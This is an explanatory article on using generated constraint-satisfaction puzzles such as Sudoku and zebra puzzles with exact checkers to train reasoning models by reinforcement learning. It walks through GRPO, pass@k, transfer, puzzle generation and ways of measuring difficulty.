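# Constraint-satisfaction puzzles with exact checkers as training environments for reasoning models

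## What is a constraint-satisfaction puzzle, and how does a model learn from one?

In a constraint-satisfaction puzzle, the solver must find a value for every unknown so that all the rules hold at once. Sudoku is the best-known example. Researchers now use such puzzles to train language models by trial and error, and most of that work dates from 2025 and 2026. A program called a generator produces as many new puzzles as the training needs. The model attempts them, and a second program, a checker (papers usually call it a verifier), marks each answer by fixed rules, so nobody has to read the answers. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) introduced a library of more than 100 generators with matching checkers, covering subjects from algebra to games. Researchers hope that a model that improves at puzzles will also improve at mathematics, science and programming, and many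 studies test whether it does.

### A small Sudoku, worked through

Formally, the unknowns are variables, and each variable has a domain, the set of values it may take. A constraint rules out certain combinations of values for some of the variables. An assignment is consistent if it breaks no constraint and complete if it gives every variable a value. A solution is an assignment that is both consistent and complete.

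In a 4×4 Sudoku the variables are the 16 cells, and the domain of each cell is the digits 1 to 4. Each row, column and 2×2 box adds a constraint: its four cells must hold four different digits. The digits printed at the start have to stay where they are. Here is a puzzle, with 0 for a blank:

```
1 0 0 4
0 4 1 0
2 0 0 3
0 3 2 0
```

Look at the second cell of the top row. Its row already contains 1 and 4 and its column contains 4 and 3, which leaves only 2. The remaining blank in that row must then be 3. The second row lacks 2 and 3, and since the first column already has a 2, the 3 goes on the left and the 2 on the right. The third row lacks 1 and 4; the second column has a 4 already, so the 1 goes there and the 4 beside it. The bottom row also lacks 1 and 4, and the 1 at the top of the first column pushes the 4 into the left corner and the 1 into the right:

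```
1 2 3 4
3 4 1 2
2 1 4 3
4 3 2 1
```

The boxes are also correct. Each step was forced, so this is the only solution among the 4⁸ = 65,536 ways to fill the eight blanks.

Some 4×4 puzzles are harder than the example above, but the same method solves them all. Gao and Huang (2026), in *What must be built in?*, counted 288 complete 4×4 grids and about 13.6 million puzzles with a single solution. They confirmed by computer that repeatedly filling the cells with only one candidate left solves every one of those puzzles. The example takes one pass, and others take up to five. In puzzles that need many passes, a legal digit can still be wrong. About half of the legal first moves in their five-pass test puzzles were mistakes, and most of those mistakes left an unsolvable board that reached a dead end only some moves later.

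The newspaper version of Sudoku has 81 cells and nine digits. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of ways to fill an empty board, ignoring the rules, as 9⁸¹. Some 9×9 puzzles can't be solved just by filling in cells that have only one possible digit, so the solver has to reason about pairs of cells or try out cases.

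### Three other puzzles

Logic-grid or "zebra" puzzles describe a row of houses whose occupants differ in name, drink, hobby and so on. The solver must work out who has what from clues such as "Arnold is not in the first house". *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) treats each attribute of each house as a variable and each clue as a constraint. Before any clues are applied, a puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)^M possible grids, which is 216 for three houses and three attributes and about 10¹⁷ for six of each.

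A Knights and Knaves puzzle is set on an island with two kinds of people: knights make only true statements, and knaves make only false ones. The solver has to work out who is which from what the islanders say. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) treats each identity as a true-or-false variable and each statement as a constraint. For example, if A says "B and I are both knaves", A has to be a knave and B a knight.

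In Countdown, the solver gets a few numbers and must combine them with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target, using each number at most once. A puzzle can have several right answers. For example, given 2, 3, 4 and 6, both 4 × 6 and 2 × 3 × 4 make 24. The checker in *Hierarchical Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) accepts any valid chain of steps, even if it differs from the stored one.

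### Learning from examples and learning from a verdict

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long stretch of working before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) uses a prompt template with instructions to put the working between one pair of markers and the answer between another. A checker can then find the answer and ignore the rest.

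There are two main ways to teach such a model Sudoku. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainer shows it puzzles with worked solutions and adjusts its weights to make each token of those solutions more probable. The model learns to imitate the solutions, which a person or a stronger model has to supply. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the trainer supplies only the puzzle. The model writes an attempt, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name RLVR. Earlier practice relied on a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced it with a checking function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and 0 for any other. Many puzzle experiments use the binary version, in which the fixed reward is 1.

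RLVR is attractive because it lets the model reach the answer in any way, but it can only reinforce what the model already manages occasionally. Many projects therefore begin by training the model to imitate worked solutions. In *AdaC-GRPO*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 300 solutions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro before using RLVR to train it to solve Sudoku boards shown as pictures. DeepSeek-AI skipped the imitation stage for its model R1-Zero because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would explore. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but it started from a large model that could already solve some of those problems.

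### One step of GRPO

A reward of 1 means little unless we know how hard the puzzle was for the model. Before 2024, the usual way to estimate this was to train a second network alongside the model to predict the model's expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which takes less compute because it replaces the second network with the model's average score over several attempts at the same question.

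Suppose the training program has just drawn the Sudoku above. The model attempts it G times, with enough randomness in its choice of tokens for the attempts to differ. Each complete attempt is a rollout. The checker scores every rollout, giving rewards r₁ to r_G, and the trainer computes an advantage for each:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here r̄ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation. If G is 8 and two of the rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The trainer then changes the weights so that the tokens of the two correct rollouts become somewhat more probable in that context and the tokens of the other six somewhat less. To keep the step small, clipping removes the incentive to push a probability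 further once it has moved a set distance, and most versions also add a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. The program then draws new puzzles and repeats the process. R1-Zero's training used 32 questions per step with 16 rollouts each. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, and Li and colleagues used 8.

With eight rollouts and a binary reward, the possible outcomes look like this:

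| Correct rollouts | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Sum of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.29 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.93 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.29 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A correct rollout gets the largest advantage when it is the only correct one in its group. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that a correct rollout's advantage equals the square root of the ratio of wrong rollouts to correct ones, and warns that a lone success may be luck. The chance of a lucky answer depends on the puzzle. Random digits in the example's eight blanks would be right once in 65,536 tries, whereas a Knights and Knaves puzzle with two islanders has only four possible answers, so a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so flawed reasoning that happens to reach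 the right answer is reinforced as much as sound reasoning.

Dividing by the standard deviation is a debatable choice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it favours questions the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong, and *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. Even with the division, a group of nearly all right or nearly all wrong answers moves the model less in total than an evenly split one, as the last column of the table shows. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) proved in general that, under binary rewards, the total size of a group's advantages is proportional to the spread of its rewards.

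### When every rollout scores the same

The top and bottom rows of the table show the main practical difficulty with training on hard puzzles. If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so the formula divides zero by a standard deviation of zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard implementations then set the advantage to 0. The same happens if all eight succeed. In both cases, the rewards don't change the model, even though it has written eight long attempts and the checker has marked them.

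How often this happens follows from the model's chance p of solving the puzzle in one try. All G rollouts agree with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With eight rollouts, the chance that all succeed or all fail is under 1% for a puzzle the model solves half the time, 43% for one it solves one time in ten, and 92% for one it solves one time in a hundred. Real training sets contain many problems that a model almost always or almost never solves. Koyluoglu gave a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, eight tries at each of 37,970 mathematics problems before any training, and it got none or all eight right on 51.4% of them.

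The problem is worse on large Sudoku boards. Li and colleagues tried DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups with identical rewards and samples new ones until the batch is full. When their training reached the 9×9 boards, 99.7% of the groups under DAPO showed no difference in correctness. Discarding them keeps the batch useful but doesn't recover the computing time used to generate them. By their formula, a puzzle the model solves once in a hundred tries requires about 100 rollouts for every eight that the trainer can use.

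Some training runs add a small bonus for formatting the answer properly. Rewards within a group of wrong answers can then differ, but only because of formatting, so the model learns nothing about Sudoku from the differences. It is more useful to choose puzzles that the model solves some of the time, or to give partial credit so that two wrong boards can earn different rewards.

### Measuring the result: pass@k and transfer

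Because the model's answers vary randomly between attempts, a single score doesn't fully describe its performance. Pass@k is the share of puzzles for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose the model makes five attempts at each of four puzzles and gets 5, 2, 1 and 0 of them right. Eight of the twenty attempts succeeded, so pass@1, the average accuracy of a single attempt, is 40%. The model solved three of the four puzzles at least once, so pass@5 is 75%.

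Those invented figures are close to real ones. In *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 4×4 Sudoku with 12 of the 16 cells blank, using a version of GRPO designed to improve the chance of success within five tries. On 1,000 test puzzles, their baseline model scored 40.9% at pass@1 and 74.2% at pass@5. For Knights and Knaves with two islanders, the scores were 56.8% and 90.6%. If every Sudoku had been equally hard for the model, a 40.9% chance per attempt would have given a pass@5 of about 93%. The lower actual score means that the model solved some puzzles often and others almost never.

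If training raises a model's pass@1 but not its pass@k at a large k, the model has become more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. A rise in pass@k at a large k is better evidence that the model now solves problems it used to miss almost every time.

Transfer is improvement on a kind of task that was not in the training data. A model that trains on Sudoku and then does better on new Sudokus has learned Sudoku, but that is not transfer. To test for transfer within a domain, Stojanovski and colleagues train a model on several tasks from one category, such as games, and test it on another task from the same category. To test for transfer across domains, they train it on one category, such as games, and test it on categories it never saw in training, such as algebra.

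Even a plain test on new puzzles needs care when the puzzles are small. There are only 288 complete 4×4 grids, so a new puzzle will often have a solution that the model saw in training. Gao and Huang kept 58 of the grids out of training to see whether this mattered. They studied small brain-inspired networks, not language models, and found that the networks that had to produce a whole solution at once were largely recalling grids from training.

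## Why train a model on puzzles that ordinary software can already solve?

Ordinary software solves Sudoku faster and more reliably than any language model. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) report in *Position* that one such program, Tdoku, takes about 2.7 millionths of a second per puzzle, and about 42 millionths for the hardest ones. It never returns a wrong grid, because it returns nothing until every rule holds. Kong and colleagues argue that neural networks should leave this kind of work to a solver, or at least let one check the result, when someone can write the rules down exactly, checking takes little computation compared with solving, and a broken rule does real damage.

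A Sudoku in a training run meets the first two conditions but not the third. Nobody needs the finished grid, and a wrong one wastes only computing time. The trainer wants to change the model's reasoning so that it is more likely to produce correct grids. *Enigmata* (2025), a puzzle collection from ByteDance's AI group Seed, makes the same distinction: a code interpreter or a solver can raise a model's puzzle score, but it doesn't directly improve the model's own reasoning. The objection that software can already solve these puzzles is a good reason for anyone who needs a staff timetable to call a solver, or have a model call one, but it is mostly irrelevant to training. The whole case for training on puzzles depends on the skill transferring to other tasks, because a model that improves only at Sudoku is a slow and unreliable substitute for a free program.

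A network can evidently solve nearly all Sudokus that start with many digits filled in without having learned the rules in a form that works on emptier boards. Kong and colleagues point to SATNet, a network designed to learn logical rules from examples. It solved 98.3% of Sudokus that started with 31 to 42 digits, but 3.2% of those that started with 17 to 34. SATNet is not a language model, so the result doesn't transfer directly to one.

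### What puzzles offer a trainer

The most obvious reason is that puzzles are easier to supply than good competition problems. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), the technical report on a large reasoning model, notes that the AIME competition releases only 30 problems a year. That was too few even for reliable testing, so the company worked with mathematicians on 100 new ones. For training, it gathered several hundred thousand competition-grade problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, then cleaned the set down to 100,000. Some of the official answers were wrong, and human experts had to review the doubtful cases.

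The stock of a hundred thousand competition mathematics problems is large, but it grows slowly and takes labour to clean, and the model learns nothing more from a problem once every rollout solves it. A programmer can write a puzzle generator in a few days, and it then produces new problems for as long as someone runs it.

New problems also make it harder for a model to answer from memory. *H²SD* (2026), a study of a training method, uses generated Sudokus, mazes and arithmetic grids partly because the model is less likely to have seen them before than problems from widely reused mathematics datasets. Stojanovski and colleagues state that no two puzzles from their library, Reasoning Gym, are identical. This is effectively true for large puzzles, but small ones such as 4×4 Sudokus must eventually repeat.

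Software can also generate some kinds of math problems in unlimited numbers. Reasoning Gym, for example, generates algebra and geometry exercises as well as puzzles. A template can produce any number of equations, but a good competition problem usually depends on an idea of its own, which a template doesn't supply.

Difficulty is also adjustable. A generator can add houses to a zebra puzzle or remove digits from a Sudoku as the model improves, whereas the difficulty of an existing mathematics problem is fixed. In *Logic-RL*, Gao, Ren and colleagues gave this control as one of their two reasons for training on logic puzzles. It is also useful for testing. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) trains models on zebra puzzles with up to seven people and six characteristics, then tests them on puzzles with one more characteristic.

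Gao, Ren and colleagues' other reason was that the answers are easy to check. For a 9×9 Sudoku, a program only has to check the 27 rows, columns and boxes and confirm that the printed digits are unchanged. Sudoku generalized to boards of any size is NP-complete. The time needed to check a grid grows roughly in proportion to the number of cells, but no known method solves every board quickly as the boards grow. Such a method would also provide a fast way to solve every other problem whose answers are quick to check. Going from a 9×9 board to a 25×25 board increases the number of cells to check about eightfold, while the number of ways to fill an empty board rises from about 10⁷⁷ to about 10⁸⁷⁴. Even ordinary software can struggle at that size. Kong and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment in which simulated annealing, a general-purpose search method, solved as few as 30% of 25×25 puzzles near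 the hardest settings.

For training, the important gap is between the work a model does to solve a puzzle and the work needed to check its answer. In *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) let their larger model write up to 28,672 tokens per attempt at a puzzle, and a few lines of code then marked the answer. NP-completeness is sometimes overemphasized here. It concerns boards that grow without limit, and Tdoku's speed shows that 9×9 boards are easy for the right program.

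Mathematics answers can be harder to check than puzzle answers. A model might write 2¹⁹ where the answer key has 524288, so ByteDance Seed used a language model to judge whether two answers were equivalent. On 456 difficult human-labelled cases, its first judge was right 82.7% of the time. A second judge, which reasoned at length before deciding, reached 99.3% but used far more computing power. Puzzle answers in a fixed format rarely need such a judge.

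Puzzles also require little specialist knowledge from the model or the people who make them. *Enigmata* stresses that programs can generate them without expert annotation, and that they test reasoning more than memory. If a model gets a chemistry question wrong, it may have reasoned badly or may not have known a fact. The rules and clues of a Sudoku are all in the prompt, so a failure has fewer possible explanations. For the same reason, training on Sudoku can't teach a model facts such as the boiling point of ethanol.

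The last argument is that puzzles often call for trial and backtracking. Liu and colleagues observe that in Sudoku and similar tasks, the solver often has to assume a value, follow the consequences and withdraw the assumption if they lead to a contradiction. They connect this with the "aha moments" that DeepSeek-AI described in R1-Zero, when the model stopped partway through a solution and reconsidered. During their training runs, they tracked the share of responses with phrases such as "recheck" or "try again" and report that reflection emerged. Counting phrases is weak evidence of reflection, since a model can write "recheck" and then repeat its mistake.

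Puzzles also vary widely in how much backtracking they demand. In *PUZZLES*, Estermann, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2024) note that hard Sudokus may require techniques such as forcing chains, in which the solver starts from a cell with two candidates and follows each through the linked cells. Gao and Huang established that the 4×4 boards used in many small experiments never require such techniques. A model trained on these boards may still have to retract its own careless mistakes, but it doesn't have to reason by cases. Anyone who defends puzzle training because it involves search should therefore check that the chosen puzzles require it.

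### The collections

*PUZZLES* came before the current wave of work on language models. Estermann and colleagues adapted the 40 logic puzzles in the programmer Simon Tatham's free collection, which includes Sudoku and Minesweeper, to a standard interface for conventional reinforcement learning. The learners were neural networks without language that received either the board's internal state or the pixels on the screen and played move by move.

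The results were mixed, even on the smallest and easiest settings. TRPO had the highest success rate, solving 70.8% of puzzle instances. Five of the 40 puzzles, including Sudoku, were not solved by any algorithm. In the main experiments, an agent was rewarded only at the end, so one that never found a solution had no success to learn from, much like a group of GRPO rollouts that all fail. A small increase in puzzle size could sharply reduce the success rate. In a sliding puzzle called Netslide, the success rate of PPO, another common algorithm, fell from 100% on a 2×3 board to 9.2% on a 3×3 board.

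A language model starts from a better position because it can read the rules and may already solve some puzzles before training. After DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025, several groups tried RLVR on puzzles. They mostly worked with a single type of puzzle, according to *Enigmata* and Liu and colleagues. Three larger collections followed in May 2025.

Reasoning Gym covers the widest range of tasks, with roughly 100 generators, only some of which make constraint-satisfaction puzzles. A November 2026 paper still used its zebra puzzle generator to make puzzles with an extra characteristic.

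*SynLogic* has 35 tasks. Liu and colleagues drew some from puzzle communities, such as Sudoku, the game of 24 and cryptarithms (sums with letters in place of digits), and others from existing reasoning tests. Almost none of those tests had published the code that generated their questions, so the team wrote its own generators and produced the data for 33 of the tasks. The team's new step was to match the difficulty of a whole varied collection to the ability of the model being trained. It made a hard set of 33,000 puzzles for a model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and an easy set of 16,000 for one with 7 billion. The smaller model's accuracy on eight tasks was still zero after training, even with easier versions, so the team removed those tasks.

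*Enigmata* has 36 tasks in seven categories. Ten are grid puzzles such as Sudoku, eight are sequential puzzles such as sliding tiles, and seven are search puzzles such as Minesweeper. The rest are graph, logic, arithmetic and code-breaking puzzles. All 36 tasks have checkers and 30 have generators, while the other six use fixed sets of puzzles. The collection also includes a separate test of 4,758 puzzles and a training recipe that mixes puzzles and mathematics in equal parts. *Enigmata* reports that adding the puzzles to the training of Seed1.5-Thinking also improved its mathematics and science, and calls these gains a "free lunch".

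These collections mix different kinds of puzzles. Sliding-tile puzzles, for example, are planning problems whose answer is a sequence of moves, so they don't naturally fit the definition of a constraint-satisfaction puzzle. A gain from training on all of *Enigmata* therefore can't be credited only to constraint-satisfaction puzzles like Sudoku.

More recent work has tried to remove the need for hand-written code. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) points out that Reasoning Gym, *SynLogic* and *Enigmata* all depend on scripts that experts wrote for each task. It proposes automating the creation of whole puzzle families and identifies reliable checking as the hard part. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) instead collects 62,231 pencil puzzles in 94 existing varieties, with step-by-step solutions. For the 300 puzzles in its test, a program can check every intermediate board as well as the final one,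 which could make them useful for training that rewards individual steps.

### Which developers train on puzzles

At least two developers have reported using puzzles to train their own large models. For Seed1.5-Thinking, ByteDance Seed generated about 10,000 puzzles of 22 kinds, including mazes, Sudoku and the game of 24. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), from the Chinese developer MiniMax, describes using about 53,000 puzzles covering 41 kinds of logic task, all made with the SynLogic software. These puzzles slightly outnumbered the mathematics problems and made up about a third of the model's reinforcement learning data.

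NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists roughly 350,000 tasks for RLVR but no puzzle set. The largest group is 135,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly about science and technology.

| Reinforcement learning tasks | ByteDance Seed, April 2025 | MiniMax, June 2025 | NVIDIA, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | about 10,000 | about 53,000 | none listed |
| Mathematics | 100,000, including other sciences | nearly 50,000 | 121,000 |
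| Competitive programming | number not given | 30,000 | 22,000 |

The counts leave out how often training returned to each task, so they are only a rough guide to how much the puzzles mattered. The two companies that used puzzles also helped to build the collections. *SynLogic* had several authors at MiniMax, including Liu, and *Enigmata* came from ByteDance Seed. Their adoption suggests that people close to the work believed in it, but it isn't independent confirmation. ByteDance Seed was fairly modest in its own summary, crediting the logic data with a significant improvement on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract visual patterns, and the mathematics data with the broader gains.

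Even if puzzles help, training on them alone may harm a model's other abilities. NVIDIA found that training on a single environment often damaged other abilities beyond recovery, so it trained on all its environments together. Neither ByteDance Seed nor MiniMax trained on puzzles alone.

### Have strong models outgrown the puzzles?

If leading models now solved every puzzle in these collections, the puzzles would give GRPO no signal for training those models and would be useful only for training small ones.

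In published tests, reasoning models have failed many of these puzzles, though most of the scores come from models released in 2025. Stojanovski and colleagues tested several models on the hard settings of Reasoning Gym, and the best, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 63.5%. In *HardcoreLogic*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested 21 reasoning models on ten familiar puzzle games and on altered versions of them. Every model did worse on the altered versions, and average accuracy fell from about 64% to about 35%.

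Sudoku-Bench, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, tests models on unusual Sudoku variants with extra rules. Some of the puzzles are simple, and others were far beyond the best models when the test appeared in May 2025. Leading models then solved fewer than 15% of the puzzles unaided. Kong and colleagues give a later score of 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5 on 100 of the puzzles, as an example of how a language model performs without a solver.

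*Pencil Puzzle Bench* has newer figures, from March 2026. It tested 51 models in two ways, by asking directly for the answer and in an agentic mode, where the model works on the puzzle over repeated steps. The best result was 56.0%, by GPT-5.2 in agentic mode at maximum reasoning effort. The paper also reports that 49% of the individual puzzles were not solved by any model. A model that solves 56% of a set leaves at most 44% of it unsolved, so the 56% is probably a score on a different selection of puzzles.

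The leading models of late 2026 would probably beat all these scores. By how much depends partly on whether the test lets them run code. A model that can run code can write a short search program to solve the puzzle, and its score then measures programming more than deduction. A fair comparison with GPT-5's scores would have to disallow such tools.

Smaller models have plenty of room to improve on these puzzles. Before puzzle training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 9.0% on the easy version of *SynLogic*, and the 32-billion-parameter model in the same family scored 12.0% on the hard version. If a model masters a set, the trainer can generate harder puzzles.

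It is less certain whether models keep learning from harder puzzles. In Liang and colleagues' tests of open models, enlarging the search space reduced accuracy the most, by as much as 74% on Binario, a puzzle in which the solver fills a grid with two symbols. A larger Binario grid has the same rules as a small one and may need no new kind of deduction, so a model that trains on it might mainly learn to keep careful track of a long solution. That could be useful in mathematics, where long solutions also go wrong through small slips, but finding a new line of argument is a different skill.

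Changing a puzzle's form or rules tests different abilities than enlarging the board does. When Liang and colleagues altered the appearance of Sudoku, for instance by replacing the square boxes with irregular regions, accuracy fell by 23%, which suggests that the models had partly learned the standard format. They also included puzzles with no solution. Weaker models tended to call a puzzle unsolvable when they had failed to solve it, while stronger ones got lost in long reasoning. Variations like these may keep puzzles useful for longer than bigger boards would, but each new rule needs new code in the generator and the checker, which takes away some of the convenience that made puzzles attractive.

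## How are puzzles generated, and how is their difficulty set?

Most generators produce a finished solution and then hide parts of it, so every puzzle has at least one solution. Making sure that the solution is unique is harder.

### Making a Sudoku

A generator can make a Sudoku in three steps:

1. Fill the whole grid correctly. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, take one known solution and scramble it. They relabel the digits and swap rows or columns that pass through the same boxes, and neither change can break a rule.
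2. Blank a cell chosen at random.
3. Run a solver to look for a second solution. If it finds one, put the digit back. Then return to step 2 with another cell.

The 4×4 puzzle worked through earlier has a 1 in its top-left corner. If the generator blanks that cell as well, the puzzle still has one solution. If it then blanks the 1 in the second row, there are two. Here is the board, followed by both solutions:

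```
0 0 0 4      1 2 3 4      3 2 1 4
0 4 0 0      3 4 1 2      1 4 3 2
2 0 0 3      2 1 4 3      2 1 4 3
0 3 2 0      4 3 2 1      4 3 2 1
```

The 1s and 3s in the top two rows can trade places without breaking a rule, so the generator has to restore the second 1. It never needs to try that cell again, because blanking more cells can only add solutions. After one pass through the cells in random order, no other digit can be removed without allowing a second solution. The generator stops sooner to make an easier puzzle.

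Li and colleagues used a simpler version for their picture Sudokus. They removed a random 10% to 40% of the digits at once, ran a solver and threw away every board with more than one solution. This produced about 3,000 puzzles a minute on an ordinary processor. Even their hardest 9×9 boards, with 40% of the digits removed, had only 32 blanks, while a newspaper Sudoku usually leaves more than half of the cells empty.

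A unique solution matters most when the checker compares answers with a stored solution, as Li and colleagues' does, because such a checker would mark any other valid grid wrong. Zeng and colleagues don't test for uniqueness, but their checker applies the rules of Sudoku directly, so it accepts any valid grid. Without a uniqueness test, however, more blanks don't always make a puzzle harder. For example, an empty 4×4 board has 288 solutions, and a model could solve it by writing out any valid grid it has memorized.

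### Making a logic grid

For zebra puzzles, the generator hides a table of facts behind clues. Lin and colleagues begin by choosing the attributes and filling in a table at random. For three houses, it might look like this:

| | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Peter | Arnold | Eric |
| Drink | tea | water | milk |
| Hobby | gardening | cooking | photography |

The generator then lists every true clue that its templates can express. Some clues place a value in a house ("the tea drinker lives in house 1"), some link two values ("Eric drinks milk") and some rule out a placement. Others give relative positions: directly left of, next to, somewhere to the right of, or with one or two houses between. The full list has many more clues than are needed to determine the answer. The generator picks a clue at random and uses a solver to check whether the remaining clues still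 allow only one table. If they do, it deletes the clue. It picks simple clues, such as direct placements, more often, so these tend to be deleted first. It repeats this until it can't delete any more.

For this table, Lin and colleagues' example has six clues left:

- Arnold does not live in house 1.
- Eric drinks milk.
- The photographer does not live in house 1.
- The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
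- Arnold drinks water.
- The milk drinker does not live in house 2.

The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left, so can't be in house 1, and the last clue rules out house 2. The milk drinker is therefore Eric, in house 3, and the cook is in house 2. Arnold, who drinks water, can't live in house 1, and Eric has house 3, so Arnold is in house 2. This leaves house 1 for Peter, who drinks tea. The photographer can't be in house 1 and the cook has house 2, so the photographer is in house 3 and the gardener is in house 1.

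All six clues are necessary. Without the last one, for example, the milk drinker could also live in house 2, and three different tables would fit.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, also start from a random table but use a wider range of clues, including ones that offer two alternatives, give the distance between two items, or depend on whether a position is odd or even. Their generator has 20 difficulty levels and goes up to 15 objects with 10 attributes each, which allows about 10¹²¹ tables. They kept only puzzles with at least 10 objects and 5 attributes.

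They can also leave redundant clues in as distractors. This may not make a puzzle harder, because a redundant clue is still true and may offer a shortcut. In their ordering puzzles, where the solver must put up to 50 objects in a line, the generator instead looks for a minimal set of clues that still determines the order.

Some generators don't start from a solution. In one task from the UltraLogic collection (Liu, Liu et al., 2026), each person in a group makes a claim about how many of them are lying. The generator draws the claims at random, tries every combination of liars and truth-tellers, and starts again unless exactly one combination fits. The number of combinations rises from 128 at the easiest level, with 7 people, to just over a million at the hardest, with 20.

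### Measuring difficulty

The number of blanks is the simplest measure of difficulty, but it doesn't account for which cells are blank. The size of the search space doesn't reflect how directly the clues give the solution. A three-house puzzle has 216 possible tables whether its clues state every placement outright or have to be combined. Search-space size is still a useful rough guide. Lin and colleagues found that most models they tested in early 2025 struggled with puzzles that had more than ten million possible tables.

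To take the clues into account, Lin and colleagues also ran each puzzle through Z3, a general-purpose solver from Microsoft, and counted the conflicts, which occur when the values the solver has tried lead to a contradiction and it has to back up. They averaged the count over 32 runs because it varies. Puzzles with no conflicts can usually be solved by following one deduction after another. Most models struggled with puzzles that had more than 20 conflicts. The count can understate how hard a puzzle is for a language model, because a long chain of easy deductions produces no conflicts but the model can miscopy a digit or forget a clue at any step.

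Li and colleagues' score for Sudoku comes closer to counting the steps a person would take. Their solver tries simple deductions first, such as filling a cell with only one candidate left, then more elaborate patterns. It searches by trial and error only when it is stuck. Each cell the solver fills adds two points to the score, and each candidate it rules out adds one. They split the puzzles of each board size into four tiers by score.

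On 9×9 boards, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 75.4% of the easiest tier and 1.7% of the hardest. Each blank adds points to a board's difficulty score, so part of that drop may reflect emptier boards. The tiers also don't rank difficulty perfectly for every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on the second and third tiers than on the easiest.

The most direct measure of difficulty is how often models solve the puzzle. UltraLogic has ten levels, with target success rates of about 100% at level 1, 70% at level 3, 50% at level 5, 30% at level 7 and 0% at level 10. A program generates sample puzzles, has several leading open models attempt them, and adjusts settings such as the number of reasoning steps until the success rate is near its target. This puts very different tasks on one scale, but the scale depends on the models used to set it. A level-5 puzzle may be far too hard for a small model, or very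 easy for next year's models.

Cheng and colleagues filtered their data by giving a weak and a strong model 16 tries at each problem. They dropped problems that the weak model solved at least 15 times, because a model would learn little from them, and problems that the strong model never solved, because many were probably faulty. They also dropped any problem that the weak model solved more often than the strong one, since this often meant that the stored answer was wrong. The filter cut their logic problems from 13,600 to 6,300. They found that filtering by difficulty improved results in the domain a model trained on but worsened transfer to other domains.

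### Difficulty that grid size misses

These measures can miss much of a puzzle's difficulty, as Liang and colleagues found with their HardcoreLogic puzzles. They estimated separately how much each kind of change reduced the accuracy of open models. For Sudoku, the estimated reductions were 39 percentage points for a larger search space, 23 for a change of form and 14 for a change of rules.

Minesweeper is the clearest case of a rule change that makes puzzles harder for models but not for a solver. Normally, each number gives the count of mines in the eight surrounding cells. In Liang and colleagues' variant, it gives the count of clusters of touching mines. Three mines in a row next to a cell would normally make its number 3, but under the new rule it is 1. The variant includes extra numbers to keep the solution unique, so its search space is slightly smaller and Z3 makes fewer decisions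 than in the original puzzles. By both measures it should be easier, but the new rule lowered the models' scores by about 30 points, more than a bigger board or extra mines did. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the model having to track which mines connect, rather than just count them.

Changing a puzzle's notation also doesn't affect how hard it is for a solver, because replacing the digits of a Sudoku with letters leaves the logic unchanged. Liang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a puzzle looks by its perplexity, which is higher when the text is less predictable to a language model. But unfamiliar notation doesn't always hurt performance, since replacing numbers with letters made almost no difference in Minesweeper. Liang and colleagues attribute most of Sudoku's 23-point loss to irregular regions, but these change which cells constrain each other as well as how the puzzle looks.

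Changing the rules requires a second uniqueness test. Suppose a Sudoku variant also requires each diagonal to contain nine different digits. If the puzzle already has only one solution under the ordinary rules, a model can ignore the diagonals and still solve it. Liang and colleagues therefore kept only puzzles that have several solutions under the ordinary rules and exactly one with the extra rule. These puzzles need more blank cells, so some of the 14 points may be due to emptier boards.

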